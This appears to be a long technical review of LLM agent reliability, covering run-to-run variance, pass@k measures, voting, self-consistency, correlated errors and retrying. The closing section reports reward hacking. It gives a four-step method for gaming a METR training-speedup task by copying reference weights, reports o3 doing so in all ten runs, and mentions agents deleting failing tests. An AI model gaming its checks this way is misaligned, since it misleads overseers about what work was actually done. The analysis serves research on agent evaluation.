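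With sampling on, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in a single run (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). A rerun after a failure would therefore succeed between 11% and 15% of the time, compared with 34% if all tasks were equally hard. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so a rerun after a failure would succeed between 15% and 20% of the time, compared with 64% for equally hard tasks.

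The second measure is the share of failures that occur on tasks the agent fails five times out of five:

(1 − pass@5) / (1 − pass@1)

This share is 72% (0.471/0.656) for DeepSWE-preview and 65% (0.238/0.365) for Devstral-2. If every task were equally hard, the shares would be 19% and 2%.

An agent that can do a task may still fail it five times in a row by chance. An agent with a 5% chance of success fails all five attempts 77% of the time, and even one with a 45% chance fails all five about one time in twenty. Milletarì and Kundu point out that seeing no successes doesn't prove the probability of success is zero, although the usual formula for the standard error then gives zero, which makes the estimate look exact. About 300 straight failures are needed to be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 1%. The 72% and 65% are therefore upper limits on the share of failures that come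 from tasks the agent can never do.

Repeated failure also doesn't prove that the agent makes the same mistake each time. On a long enough task, sampling might pick at least one disastrous token in nearly every run, so that all five runs fail in different ways while a greedy run would succeed. If this were common, greedy decoding should have raised the KTH scores, but it didn't.

The study's largest gain from repeated tries came at temperature zero, where sampling is turned off, so sampling randomness doesn't explain it. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks on one try and 60.3% within five.

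### Variation between tasks and within them

Suppose someone picks one result at random from a large table of runs. It may differ from the average because of which task it came from or because of which run it was. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the variance into a part between tasks and a part within tasks. For results that are either pass or fail, the split is

pass@1 × (1 − pass@1) = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) within tasks

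The last term is again pass^1 − pass^2, so the split contains the same information as the rerun measure. All of agent A's variance is within tasks, and all of agent B's is between tasks. Within-task variance is 33% to 44% of the total for DeepSWE-preview and 23% to 31% for Devstral-2.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that gives partial credit. The variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation and differences between runs for 22%.

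The variation within tasks came from a minority of them. On the median task, the five scores had a standard deviation of only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But scores on 22 tasks moved between the benchmark's pass, partial and fail bands, with an average standard deviation of 0.350. Claude passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time.

The two parts of the variance also respond differently to more testing. Milletarì and Kundu show that if an agent attempts M tasks N times each, the variance of its average score, as an estimate of how it would do on similar tasks in general, is

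(variance between tasks + average variance within tasks / N) / M

Running an agent more times on the same tasks reduces the variance between runs, but not the variance from differences in task difficulty. For DeepSWE-preview, these variances are about 0.09 and 0.14. One run of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and ten runs reduce it only to 1.7. When comparing two agents on the same tasks, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, so repeated runs help more.

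Treating repeated runs of a task as separate tasks makes a result look more certain than it is. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points when they kept the runs grouped by task and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 runs.

Newer agents also have mixed results on many tasks. Sediqin and colleagues analysed public leaderboard runs of five agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 command-line tasks. The agents were Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each had mixed results on between 27% and 42% of the tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of them at least once in the later runs.

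Most failures still repeated across runs. Across the five agents, 150 of the 330 first runs failed, and in 100 of those cases the agent also failed every other run of the task. That two-thirds share is about the same as for the older models in the KTH study. The table compares these results. Its last two columns are calculated from the others, and the Terminal-Bench pass@1 uses first runs only.

| Agent and benchmark | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Chance that a rerun succeeds after a failure | Failures on tasks that failed every run |
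|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 11–15% | 72% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 15–20% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% | 3–5% | 90% |
| Five agents, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 54.5% | 69.7% | 33.9% | 16–21% | 67% |

In the row for Agents' Last Exam, partial credit counts as failure, which makes repeated failure more common. A few Terminal-Bench tasks had fewer than five valid runs.

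How much an agent's results vary from run to run depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, with mixed results on 27% of tasks compared with 36%. But it varied more on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, changing bands on 38% of them compared with 22%.

### Accuracy and consistency

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, but the consistency of outcomes from run to run improved only modestly. This suggests that variation between runs is not just a symptom of weak models. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys other researchers had checked.

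The temperature was zero for every model that allows users to set it, so sampling can't explain those models' inconsistency. The reasoning models ran at their default settings, which probably include sampling.

The consistency score accounts for part of the lag. It is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails all five runs of a task gets a perfect score of 1. If a better version of the agent succeeds in three of the five, its score on that task drops to 0.04, although users are better off. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows the effect across whole benchmarks. The least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate succeeds on 80.0% and has a consistency of 0.85. The lowest consistency, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time.

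Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. A simpler explanation is that small models fail more tasks every time, and failing every time raises their consistency score. Comparing large and small models only on tasks where both have similar success rates would help distinguish the two explanations.

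The rerun measure avoids this problem because it covers only failures. The average of p(1 − p) is a quarter of one minus the consistency score. With five runs per task, that figure is too low on average, and multiplying it by 5/4 corrects this. Dividing the result by the failure rate gives the chance that a rerun of a failed run succeeds. This chance ranges from about 8% for the least accurate of the 15 agents to 31% for one that succeeds on 71% of tasks, so for all 15 a failed run would most likely fail again. These figures are approximate because the tracker averages the two benchmarks.

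The chance of a successful rerun tends to be higher for more accurate agents. It is 19% to 31% for the five agents that succeed on more than 70% of tasks, and 8% to 13% for the three that succeed on less than 30%. As agents improve and fail less often, luck may account for a larger share of their failures.

### Repeated runs with a fixed environment

The studies above let the agents' surroundings vary to some extent. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) removed that variation by building ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email account, that always return the same result for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs.

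The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order from run to run, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they gave the tools, such as search terms and message texts, varied more, averaging 0.69. When an agent's order similarity on a task was at least 0.90, it completed the task correctly 90% of the time, compared with 61% otherwise. Variation in the details had no clear relation to success, probably because different search terms often find the same email.

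Sampling with a fixed environment produced plenty of variation, much of it harmless. The experiment had no comparison at temperature zero, so it doesn't show how much of the variation came from sampling rather than rounding. Task difficulty could also explain the link between order and success, as in Mehta's HotpotQA study.

Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", reduced the similarity of the details from 0.72 to 0.52. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying a task improves consistency more than changing the model does. The data don't clearly support this, because average similarity ranged from 0.57 to 0.81 across models, which is a slightly larger gap. However, the gap between models could be due to chance. More variation on vague requests also didn't necessarily mean more failures, because the marking accepted several approaches.

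Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps and suggests monitoring those steps to catch unusual runs. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

Questions that require no tools avoid the problem of a changing environment. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five got every family right at least once in four tries, so they had the necessary ability.

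The drop from about 97% to 86% combines variation between runs with systematic errors on particular variants. A model that always answers three variants correctly and always gets the fourth wrong would score 75% on single tries and zero on consistency for that family, even though its results never vary from run to run.

The benchmark also leaves out the many easy questions that models never miss, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text. If unlucky wording were the cause, errors should be spread more evenly across subjects, so their concentration suggests that models have a specific weakness in reading images.

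### What else changes between runs

Variation between runs reflects rounding and changes in the environment as well as sampling. If a tool times out on one run and works on the next, the results look the same as if the agent had drawn a bad token and then a good one.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, added faults such as timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses to agents' tool calls on 20 small tasks. An agent with a simple loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults. An agent that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Each unrecovered fault could make an otherwise successful run fail, regardless of which tokens the model sampled.

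Faults in the software around a model can also cause repeated failure. Princeton's researchers audited the scaffold they had used for GAIA and found that agents failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. In a table of results, this would have looked like a systematic error in the model. They also found that agents could get some of the correct answers from a file on the same machine or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. Such leaks can make an agent look more accurate and more consistent than it is.

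Sediqin and colleagues tried to exclude such problems by dropping runs in which the account had run out of credit, the machine had failed or the agent had made no tool calls. Even so, two rounds of testing with the same settings gave different results. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 25% of 87 tasks. In the second, which used 50 of the same tasks, it changed bands on 46%. Five runs per task give only a rough estimate, but the confidence intervals barely overlap, so something in the model's service or the machines may have changed between the two rounds.

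The KTH results can be used to check for disturbances that affect a whole run of the benchmark, such as an overloaded server. These would make many tasks fail together, so total scores would vary more than if tasks varied independently. With 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation of the total score is the square root of the average p(1 − p) divided by 500, where p is a task's probability of success. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, this formula predicts 1.2 to 1.4 points, and the actual figure was 1.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, it predicts 1.0 to 1.2, and the actual figure was 1.1. Disturbances shared by many tasks were therefore probably small. The check can't detect disturbances that affect one task at a time, such as a test timing out on a slow machine, so the study can't separate their effects from those of sampling and rounding.

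## Which errors voting and retrying can remove

When an agent's results vary from run to run, a user can run it several times and take the most common answer (voting), or try again until an attempt succeeds (retrying). Voting corrects an error only if the agent gives the right answer more often than any other. Retrying can work even when success is rare, but a person or a program has to recognise the success.

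### Taking the most common answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simple form of voting called self-consistency. The model answers the same question many times with sampling on, reasoning step by step each time. A program extracts the final answer from each response, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common answer.

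Voting produced large gains for the stronger models of the time. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B improved from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. The much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Voting can beat greedy decoding because different lines of reasoning often lead to the same answer. Suppose three lines, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, lead to the right answer, and one with a probability of 0.25 leads to a wrong answer. The remaining 0.30 is spread thinly over many other wrong answers. The most probable line leads to a wrong answer, but the right answer has a total probability of 0.45 and usually wins the vote.

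With two possible answers and 11 independent votes, the right answer wins if it gets at least six. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, then

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(11 − j), for j from 6 to 11

Majority voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. With 11 votes, a 60% chance of being right rises to 75%, and a 40% chance falls to 25%. With 101 votes, the same two chances become 98% and 2%.

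With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are diverse. If seven wrong answers have a 10% chance each, the expected tally after 40 votes is 12 for the right answer and 4 for each of the others. But if one wrong answer has a 40% chance, it will usually win. The book's claim that accuracy always improves with more votes therefore holds only for questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely one.

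Voting is harder to apply to agents. Wang and colleagues point out that the method needs answers from a fixed set, so that a program can count matches. But two correct patches for the same bug, or two good replies to a customer, may have little text in common. An agent could vote on each action before taking it, but only where there are few enough options for the votes to match.

### When voting makes answers worse

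In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting makes a correct answer less likely. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options each. Each model answered each question at least 64 times. For every question, Bahuguna compared the chance that a single answer was right with the chance that a vote among 64 answers was right.

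| Model | Single answer | Vote of 64 | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting raised average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the losses were mostly small and some of the gains were large. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 40, and each question has only one wrong answer that the model ever gives. If it answers each question once, it gets 30 right on average. With very many votes, it gets all 40 of the easier questions right and none of the others, so its average rises by ten points even though voting lowers its accuracy on 60% of the questions.

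Bahuguna counted a drop of any size as harm, so the percentages include questions that the model already almost never got right. The largest drops were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Llama's results are also less surprising because its single answers were barely more accurate than random guessing, which would score 25%.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly reports that voting helps on easy questions but makes no difference or does harm on hard ones. It measures difficulty by the model's own success rate on each question, so the arithmetic above predicts this result.

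Users could avoid the harm from voting if they could tell in advance which questions to vote on. Bahuguna tried using agreement among answers to choose the questions. The program drew eight answers, accepted the most common one if it made up at least three quarters of them, and otherwise took a vote over 64 answers. This saved some computation but left Qwen's accuracy at 36.8%. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness on these questions. When at least three quarters of all a model's answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

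Bahuguna also looked at the probabilities Qwen gave the answer options when it wrote its final letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as probable as the next option, so sampling could hardly have changed it at that point. The disagreement must have come from an earlier draw that led the model's written reasoning towards a different conclusion.

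Bahuguna lacked the budget to run reasoning models, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five tests, eight times per problem. Each model's weights were the same in both modes, so only the reasoning could explain the differences between modes.

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike, which makes them harder to outvote. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched rose from 30% to 49%, and it rose in all nine other comparisons. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so voting could fail on fewer problems.

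In Althoubi's wider comparison of eight model configurations, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors that models made with a single answer on MATH-500, both for reasoning models and for the rest. On the other four tests, it removed about 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'. Methods that gave more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, test and model.

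### Arbitrary errors and systematic ones

A model can be wrong because it has no settled answer or because it has settled on a wrong one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of error a confabulation, a false claim that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one try and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on another. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from systematic falsehoods, which a model repeats because it learned a common misconception, because it was rewarded for false statements, or because its reasoning fails in a consistent way.

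Their method detects confabulations by asking the same question about ten times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and a split of six to four gives 0.67. A high value means the answer is probably arbitrary. Across several open models from 2023, the method scored a wrong answer higher than a right one in about 79% of random pairs (an AUROC of about 0.79), compared with 50% for guessing.

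An arbitrary error occurs partly because the model hasn't learned the fact, and sampling makes the error visible by producing different answers. Greedy decoding would give the same answer about sotorasib every time. If that answer were the wrong protein, the arbitrary error would look systematic, and the user would have no disagreement between answers to warn them.

Checking whether a model's answers disagree can't reveal an error that it repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as "self-consistent" if the model's greedy answer and 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same thing and were wrong. Such agreement doesn't prove that the model could never answer differently, just as failing every run of a task doesn't prove that an agent could never succeed. The low temperature also makes agreement more likely.

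Tan and colleagues tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. As the models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. By contrast, in Rabanser and colleagues' data on agent tasks, more accurate agents were more likely to succeed on a second try after a failed run. A trivia question mostly tests whether a model has learned one fact, while an agent task has many steps where even a capable model can make a mistake.

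Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors well but failed on self-consistent ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about 0, the lowest possible value, while some right answers have higher entropy because the model occasionally gives a different answer. The detector therefore ranks self-consistent errors among the answers least likely to be wrong.

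Detectors that use the model's internal activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.79 on the same self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations, recorded as it processed the first model's answer, raised this to 0.87. Activations can therefore provide some evidence that an answer is wrong when asking the same model again does not.

More recent models also repeat many of their errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They reworded each question, reordered its options, translated it or added irrelevant details, with three variants of each change, rather than only repeating the same question. They scored the answers' consistency from 0 to 1.

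| Consistency across variants | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistent answers were far more likely to be right, but the models were consistent so often that 60% of all their errors were in the consistent group. Accepting only consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. An error that persists through rewording and translation is unlikely to result from random token sampling.

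Agreement between samples is less informative on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed GPQA answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's models, with 50 samples per question. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The participants hadn't recorded which version of the model they used, but when Ding repeated part of the test with a fixed version, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than its smaller counterpart and no more accurate. In a check on 48 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those.

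Some of these repeated errors may be faults in the test. Ding notes that a few of the GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Others come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most frequent answer stayed the same across all orders on only 35% of questions. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test had only 48 questions, but the result suggests that the model sometimes kept choosing the same letter regardless of which answer it labelled, a problem that repeating the question in its original order would not reveal.

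### Do different models make different mistakes?

When one model keeps making the same mistake, polling several models works well if their errors are independent. For example, three independent judges that are each right 92% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 98% of the time.

Real models are less independent than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

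Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because test writers design some wrong options to be tempting. Even people who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. But a tempting wrong option wins the vote whatever the reason for the agreement.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the result from Kim and colleagues, who looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, and the total from which they calculated the 9.6% includes questions that Llama got right. A second model can thus help a good deal if it can answer questions that the first gets wrong, but much less if both tend to fail on the same questions.

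Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from the RewardBench test. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate, well short of the 98% that independent judges would reach. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, voting lowered accuracy from an average of 71% to 68%.

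The judges' errors on RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a ρ of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The measure describes how much random noise is left in the average of the votes, so it doesn't directly predict how often the majority is right.

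Adding weaker models made the panel more diverse but not the most accurate. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. The larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0% for the six, but a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time.

A panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models can also lower the accuracy of a vote that counts every model equally.

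At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, which the paper takes to mean that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of them.

Engineers met the same problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several programs written by separate teams and follow the majority, assuming the programs will fail at different times. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran every program on a million random test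 cases.

The programs were very reliable on their own. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the replies were surprisingly similar. None of these programs picked its output at random, so the shared failures came from the difficulty of the problem and how people approached it.

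### Retrying needs a check and a way back

Voting fails when the right answer is rare, but retrying may still work. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task. A majority vote over 11 attempts would almost never pick the right result. Ten attempts would include at least one success 65% of the time, and a perfect check, such as a complete set of tests for a program, would find it.

Even a perfect check and up to five attempts would have removed only about a third of the failures on the coding and command-line benchmarks in the previous section, because the rest were on tasks that the agent failed in every run.

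Most checks aren't perfect. A set of tests may miss a bug, and a confirmation page may appear although the booking has gone wrong. If a check accepts a bad result, the retries stop there. They also stop if a failed attempt does damage that nobody can undo, for example by paying a refund to the wrong customer. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and f the share of failures that end the process for either reason. If attempts are independent and the check never rejects a good result, the chance of eventual success with unlimited retries is

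p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | f = 0 | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| 10% | 100% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% | 5% |

Retrying works well for an agent that usually succeeds, even if the check on its results sometimes passes bad ones. If the agent rarely succeeds, it makes so many failed attempts for each success that most of the results that pass such a check are bad. If the agent can never do the task, more attempts only make it more likely that a bad result passes.

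For some errors, f can be much higher when the check is a language model. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. Retrying with such a judge therefore doesn't remove the errors that the judge also makes, only those it can detect.

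Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve this, and newer judges may vary less. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), models read records of agents' runs and named the step where each run went wrong. One GPT-6 judge gave the same answer in all three passes on 15 of 20 runs, and another did so on 19. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's older o3 did so on fewer than half. A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, but there is less for a vote among its answers to correct.

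Making failed attempts harmless is often easier than making the check perfect. A coding agent can work on a copy of the project, so a bad patch never reaches the original. An agent that writes to customers can save its messages as drafts until they pass a check. Each new attempt should also start without the earlier errors in its context. Some tasks allow none of this. An agent negotiating a price with a supplier can't take back an offer and try again as if it had never made it.

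### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model that lacks a fact can abstain or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. To calculate the "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and finds the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The firm published the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the rates for the other three models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

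| Model | Effort setting | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 4% |

These language models all normally generate text by sampling, so sampling alone can't explain a fifteenfold difference. The models differ in how much probability they assign to saying they don't know rather than giving a specific answer, and that depends mainly on their training. The comparison isn't exact, because each model missed different questions and the effort settings varied. A model with a low rate also isn't necessarily more knowledgeable, and it may abstain on questions it would have got right.

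Training could produce such differences through the way it scores wrong answers. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, earns 0 for abstaining and loses c points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. With a 1-point penalty, it should guess only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a 9-point penalty, only when it is more than 90% likely.

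Sampling can still affect the answer to a particular question. Suppose a model abstains in 40% of runs and otherwise names one of twelve wrong dates, each with a 5% chance. A single run gives a false date 60% of the time, but the most common response is to abstain, so voting would usually prevent the error. If the wrong answers were all the same date, voting would usually return that date.

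## When the agent has learned or been given the wrong goal

An agent can fail at its task while competently doing something else. For example, a coding agent may find a failing test, work out what it checks and delete it cleanly, but leave the bug in place. If it does this on some runs and fixes the bug on others, its results vary just as they would if it sometimes sampled a bad token.

### Missing ability and wrong goals

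Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the bug is still there afterwards. Apart from bad luck and unclear instructions, there are three possible reasons:

- Lack of ability: the agent can't find the fault or can't write the fix.
- Goal misgeneralization: training rewarded the right thing, but the agent learned a goal that only coincided with it. If the fault always lay in the most recently edited file during training, the agent may have learned to rewrite that file. It will then do so skilfully in a project where the fault lies elsewhere.
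- Goal misspecification: the reward or the instruction didn't express what its author wanted. If training rewarded passing tests and the agent could edit the tests, weakening a test earned as much as fixing the bug.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal way to tell a wrong goal from missing ability. An agent has misgeneralized if it earns little of the intended reward in a new environment and, on average, its trajectories satisfy

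Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R) > Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here τ is a trajectory, R runs over possible rewards, d runs over programs that pursue no goal, and η is how plausible each reward or program is in advance. The inequality means that a goal explains the behaviour better than aimless action. An agent that keeps walking into walls earns little reward and fails the inequality, while one that skilfully crosses a level to the wrong place satisfies it. Langosco and colleagues calculated both sums for a small grid world. Nobody can list every goal a language model agent might have, so researchers rely on experiments.

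### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without hitting enemies or obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin, and going right seems easier to learn.

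Changing the sampler would not have made this agent pursue the coin. Suppose the coin is ten steps to its left, and at every point the agent moves right with probability 0.90, moves left with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays put. With greedy decoding, it always moves right. With sampling, its chance of ever reaching the coin is (0.05/0.90)^10, or about one in 3.6 trillion. Doubling the temperature replaces the ratio 0.05/0.90 with its square root, which raises the chance to about one in 1.9 million. At much higher temperatures, the agent would wander at random and probably hit an obstacle before it reached the coin. Temperature doesn't change the agent's ranking of moves, which puts right ahead of left wherever the coin is.

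An agent with the wrong goal can still get the coin often, because the coin sometimes lies in its path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin and succeeded about three times in five.

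Changing the training did redirect the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. All these experiments kept the reward the same and changed only the variety of training levels.

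### How a coding agent games its score

With language model agents, the best-measured wrong goals come from misspecification. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. One of METR's research tasks asks an agent to speed up a script that trains a language model. The score is the logarithm of the running time in seconds, and lower is better. A result is valid if the trained model's weights are close enough to those of a reference model. An agent can hack this task in four steps:

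1. It reads the scoring program, which checks the running time and the final weights but not whether any training took place.
2. It finds the reference model's weights on the same machine.
3. It replaces the training code with a command that copies those weights into the output folder.
4. The scoring program measures a short running time and no difference in the weights, and accepts the result.

If honest work cut the time from 300 seconds to 200, the score would improve from 5.7 to 5.3, while copying the weights in 5 seconds would improve it to 1.6. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent researcher gave this task to OpenAI's o3 ten times, and a judge model classed all ten runs as hacks. o3's visible reasoning included the fragment "Real training is unnecessary for scoring".

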